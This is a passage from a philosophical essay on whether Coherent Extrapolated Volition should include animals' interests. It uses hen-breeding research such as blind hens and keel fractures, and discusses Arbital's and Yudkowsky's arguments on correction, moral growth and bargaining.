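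After choosing a theory, the designers still have to decide how to apply it. If they count the number of desires a hen satisfies rather than the share, the altered hen does badly because she has so few. If they use a theory of functioning, they have to specify what kind of animal she is. John Webster, a critic of utilitarian views of animal welfare, wants people to respect an animal's *telos*, its biological and psychological essence, which he illustrates with "the pigness of a pig". According to *Applying New Breeding Technologies to Increase Animal Welfare*, people often think telos matters to animals but need not coincide with their welfare. But breeders might change the telos too, and the altered hen functions perfectly by the standard of her own breed. Bernard Rollin defended changing the telos of livestock for the animals' own benefit. In *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, Milligan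 (2022) objects that Rollin's approach leaves out some important harms.

Animal scientists' practical tests don't avoid the problem. *The Ethics of Laying Hen Genetics* (Fernyhough, Nicol and colleagues, 2019) draws on two questions from the biologist Marian Dawkins: will a change improve the animals' health, and will it give them something they want? These are good questions to ask about a new perch, but the answer to both could also be yes for the altered hen, since she has all she wants and may well suffer fewer injuries.

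Fernyhough and colleagues reject breeding hens for docility or reduced senses. They think relying on blind hens would be unacceptable on every ethical view they discuss, including Peter Singer's. That seems too strong. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* that if blind hens did suffer less, anyone who thinks only welfare matters would have to consider them an improvement on the hens that farms keep now. Such a person could still oppose breeding them if it would hinder something better, such as a safe free-range system.

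The loss of neutrality is limited as long as the animals stay as they are. An ordinary hen in a cage does badly on all three theories, so designers could let her out without choosing between them. The theories disagree when someone can change the hen to fit the cage, and a powerful AI could probably do this much faster than breeders. The designers could forbid the AI to change what animals want to suit their housing, but that would be a moral rule of the designers' own. It might also prevent breeding hens that injure one another less, which Fernyhough and colleagues favor.

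### Correction

If an AI misreads Fred, he can listen to its explanation and tell it that it is wrong. The AI is also supposed to consider beforehand whether he would later regret what it did for him. Yudkowsky writes, "If we scream, the rules change", and he wants the AI to change them early if it can predict the scream. He sees no need for a clause that lets people reject the whole system, because an objection to it is one more thing that they want.

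A hen can scream too, and an AI should pay attention when she does. But people have to work out why she is screaming, and they may not notice problems she doesn't scream about.

Blind hens are a good example. In 1985, Ali and Cheng studied hens that a natural mutation had made blind from hatching. The birds did not peck out one another's feathers or eat one another, and they laid more eggs on less feed than sighted hens. Ali and Cheng found no physiological sign that the blind hens were more stressed. The mutation seemed to be good for both farmers and hens.

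Sandøe and colleagues describe later studies that were less encouraging. Blind birds gathered in groups less and were less likely to do things at the same time as the rest of the flock. They walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into other birds. In one experiment nearly 30 percent of the blind chicks died, compared with 4 percent of the sighted ones. Ali and Cheng watched their birds only from 20 to 28 weeks of age, so they couldn't have seen early deaths. The later birds also carried different mutations, so the studies don't necessarily contradict each other. But anyone who had redesigned egg farming after the first study would have seriously risked the hens' welfare, and the hens couldn't have told them what the study had missed.

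Evidence can correct many mistakes of this kind. Fernyhough and colleagues mention that hens with a broken keel, the large bone in the breast, prefer places where they have received painkillers. This is good evidence that the fracture hurts, even if a farmer assumed otherwise.

It is harder to see how evidence from animals could correct a theory of welfare. In one study, sighted hens spent 21.2 percent of their time pecking at their surroundings, and hens blind from hatching spent 8.2 percent. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that the blind hens may miss out on some pleasure. On a desire theory, they may have lost nothing if they want to peck less. On a functioning theory, they have lost something even if they neither enjoy pecking nor want to do it. We couldn't find out which theory is right by measuring pecking more accurately.

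A woman in a comfortable institution could say that she isn't in pain and has everything she asks for, but that this still isn't the life she wants. Her carers would then have a reason to doubt their theory of desire as well as their treatment of her. The altered hen will never give anyone a reason to doubt the theory, because breeders have removed the wants that would have made her protest. An AI could keep billions of hens like her for centuries and find no sign of a mistake in their behavior, so only people, or an AI reasoning as people do, could discover it.

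This is probably the worst loss for the animals. Mistakes about what is good for them will happen under any theory, and the animals might never complain about the worst ones.

### Growth

Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligent AI. If they had written their values directly into it, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. To avoid this, they would have needed a way to recognize moral progress without knowing where it would lead. Arbital suggests allowing the changes in values that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

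Yudkowsky thinks present-day people need the same protection. He imagines them realizing that some common practice is a crime against humanity, as slavery was. His candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages.

A fixed list of a hen's interests would rule out this kind of progress. The list has to change mainly because people will learn more about hens and find better ways to think about what they have learned. The hen's own values don't need the same room to develop, since she has never revised them through argument and won't become wiser and reject them. Her tastes may change as she ages, but an AI can watch for that.

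Breeding shows how quickly a list of interests can go out of date. Fernyhough and colleagues explain that breeders selected hens almost entirely for egg production, which suited cages, where the birds had little to cope with. As farms moved hens into barns and yards, their ability to perch, explore and live in a large flock began to matter. Studies have found broken keels in 22 to 44 percent of caged hens and 28 to 89 percent of hens in other systems, where they have more things to fly into. An AI whose list included unbroken bones but not perching or wing flapping might put all the hens back in cages. Fernyhough and colleagues would prefer hens that have stronger bones and move around better.

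The designers could instead tell the AI to do whatever is good for hens, and treat any list as a first guess. Arbital warns people who want an AI simply to do what is right that the designers must give it a question it can compute, "not a word", and "good for hens" has the same problem.

Borrowing from CEV, the AI could ask what people would conclude about hens' welfare if they knew more and had considered more arguments. This is different from asking what people want to happen to hens. A man who wants cheap eggs can admit that a cage is bad for the hen. His wish for cheap eggs may still bias his judgment, but better self-understanding might help him notice the bias.

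That would restore most of the room for growth. It would also restore some neutrality, because the designers would no longer choose a theory of welfare themselves. They would still have to decide how to improve people's judgment and what to do if well-informed people disagreed.

Future hens couldn't settle the question, because an AI that controlled their breeding could produce birds that were happy with almost anything it had decided to do. Arbital rejects the idea of an AI that acts on its prediction of what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would influence what they think. An AI would have even more influence over hens if it controlled their breeding.

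### Agreement

Arbital also defends CEV as something people could accept before they agree about morality. Its example is two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants to build the other's figure into an AI, and a figure in between would satisfy neither of them. But they might agree to give the AI good rules for learning from evidence and let it work out the mass.

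CEV is meant to do the same for values. Alice may think the AI should follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, but she can't expect Carol to support this unless Carol thinks Alice's volition is closer to her own. Extrapolating everyone's volition is a compromise they could all accept without having to adopt another's idea of a good life.

Adding animals' interests directly would make the compromise harder to accept. Alice, Bob and Carol would have to agree to a way of judging hens' welfare and a rate for weighing it against their own wishes. Some people would get less of what they want, and the hens have nothing to offer them in return.

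Some defenders of CEV therefore think it is confused to ask whether animals *deserve* a place in the extrapolation base. On their view, a place goes to people whose cooperation the project needs and isn't a sign of moral standing. Building an AI doesn't require animals' cooperation, and people who care about animals will bring that concern into the base with them. These defenders also think that the difficult question of how to treat animals can wait until humanity is wiser.

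They also worry about where the additions would stop. If vegans insist on including animals, others may insist on trees, dead ancestors or a God whose wishes have infinite weight. If each group refuses to join without its own addition, the groups will not reach an agreement, and the strongest will do as they like.

Critics answer that including only humans and trusting them to care about animals is like including only Americans and trusting them to care about foreigners. They say that if only a quarter of a society's thinking, feeling beings were human, it would plainly be wrong to make the rest depend on human concern. Waiting also doesn't leave the question open in the way defenders suggest, because once an AI runs on human volitions, other beings can join only if those volitions let them in.

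A real bargain might not even treat all humans equally, since the heads of AI companies and governments would probably demand a larger share. A defender can reply that one vote for each living person is simple enough for outsiders to check in an AI's instructions, and that almost any reasonable division is better than a race to seize control.

The defenders have a good explanation of why animals are not parties to the bargain, but a bargain can be unfair to those outside it. Two countries could divide a third country's land in a way that both found fair, and even if the agreement lasted for centuries, it would still wrong the people who lived on the land.

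So it matters whether human wishes would in fact protect animals. Arbital relies on a small minority who care strongly. But CEV acts only where people's wishes cohere. In Arbital's illustration, the AI stops a machine from turning people into paperclips but doesn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. The treatment of animals might be more like the choice of toppings, with too little agreement for the AI to act. After any amount of reflection, some people may still want to preserve wild places exactly as they are, or to live on a traditional farm with unmodified animals. They wouldn't need to enjoy animals' pain to want this, but some of the animals would still starve or be eaten alive.

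Giving weight to strong feelings can also be dangerous, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 addition to Arbital's page, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In one model of bargaining, each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good. The others would fear a 1% chance of that hell so much that the group could demand the entire future. Yudkowsky therefore rejects this starting point. Any replacement has to keep a cruel minority from using its strong wishes this way without silencing a minority that feels strongly about protecting animals. It may have to consider what each group wants as well as how strongly.

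Arbital already does something like this for a selfish majority like the one Yudkowsky imagined, which wants to create artificial people and hurt them. Arbital asks what would be fair to the artificial people, and proposes a remedy with several steps:

1. The AI works out everyone's extrapolated volition.
2. It asks whether the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would find the result too horrible to allow. If not, it goes ahead.
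3. If so, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard others' volitions and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition then judges the new result. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The artificial people don't exist yet, have contributed nothing, and can't threaten anyone, but Arbital still allows the terms of the bargain to change for their sake. Someone who accepts this can't exclude hens merely because they have no bargaining power, though she may still think artificial people matter more.

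Losing agreement is a serious practical problem. A target that gave hens' interests great weight might be morally better but never get built, because too many powerful people would oppose it. Those people might accept weaker protection if they had to give up little for it, and people who care about animals could make it a condition of their support. The hens would still depend on human wishes, but these would be the wishes of people alive now, known before the AI was switched on.

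### How hypothetical is a person's volition?

A supporter of interests could answer that these comparisons make CEV look better than it is. They contrast a hen that can't speak up with a person who can, but a far-extrapolated person can't speak up either. She exists only as a model, and the actual woman may find the model's wishes incomprehensible. If an AI is allowed to act on those wishes, her case seems to differ from the hen's only in degree.

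The point about correction has a strong reply. In Arbital's example, the Greeks look at the future that their own extrapolated volitions would choose and recoil because it contains no glorious deaths in combat. Yudkowsky similarly imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Most abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage. He doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. If people's horror doesn't show that an extrapolation of their volition has gone wrong, they aren't much better placed than the hen to correct it.

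An extrapolated self might also give the actual person bad advice. A reader commenting on Arbital's page mentions the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected version of someone might find her real life so hopeless by comparison that it would recommend death. The reader suggests limiting the extrapolated version to knowledge and skills the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see her as misinformed rather than hopeless. The same limit would keep an extrapolated hen very close to an ordinary hen.

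People can still follow the first part of the path from their present choices to their extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky expects the gap between the two to narrow as people become wiser, until a direct vote could take over. An extrapolation is therefore partly a forecast that real people may one day confirm or reject, whereas no hen will ever be able to confirm or reject an account of her interests. This difference is large, though it may be one of degree.

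The reply does better against the claim that CEV is neutral. Yudkowsky admits that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, so the designers' first choice could shape everything that follows. CEV also needs some idea of welfare when a person's wishes don't settle what would help her. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could give her whatever she would pick from all three, the slice she would enjoy most, or what she would ask for once she understood that her preferences are circular. These methods could give different answers, and the second amounts to using a theory of pleasure. But she could tell the AI which method she preferred or choose her own pizza, whereas with hens the designers would need a theory from the start.

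If breeders or engineers could alter people as thoroughly as the hen in the cage, CEV might do no better. Extrapolating from a mind with no interest in freedom might never produce a reason to want it. People have an advantage at present partly because nobody has yet been able to change them so completely.

The reply narrows the difference between the two cases on growth but doesn't remove it. In both, an AI would have to predict how people's views would change as they learned more, whether those views were about their own lives or the lives of hens. But people live by the values they develop, whereas a better theory of hens' welfare doesn't change the hens' own outlook.

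The reply doesn't help with agreement. Alice, Bob and Carol would accept or reject CEV with the minds they have now, so it doesn't matter to the bargain that their extrapolated selves are hypothetical. Arbital observes that people can agree more easily on a method when nobody knows what result it will produce. Alice can agree to her own extrapolated volition partly because she has no idea what it will require of her. She has a much clearer idea of what the hens' interests would require, which could make her less willing to agree.
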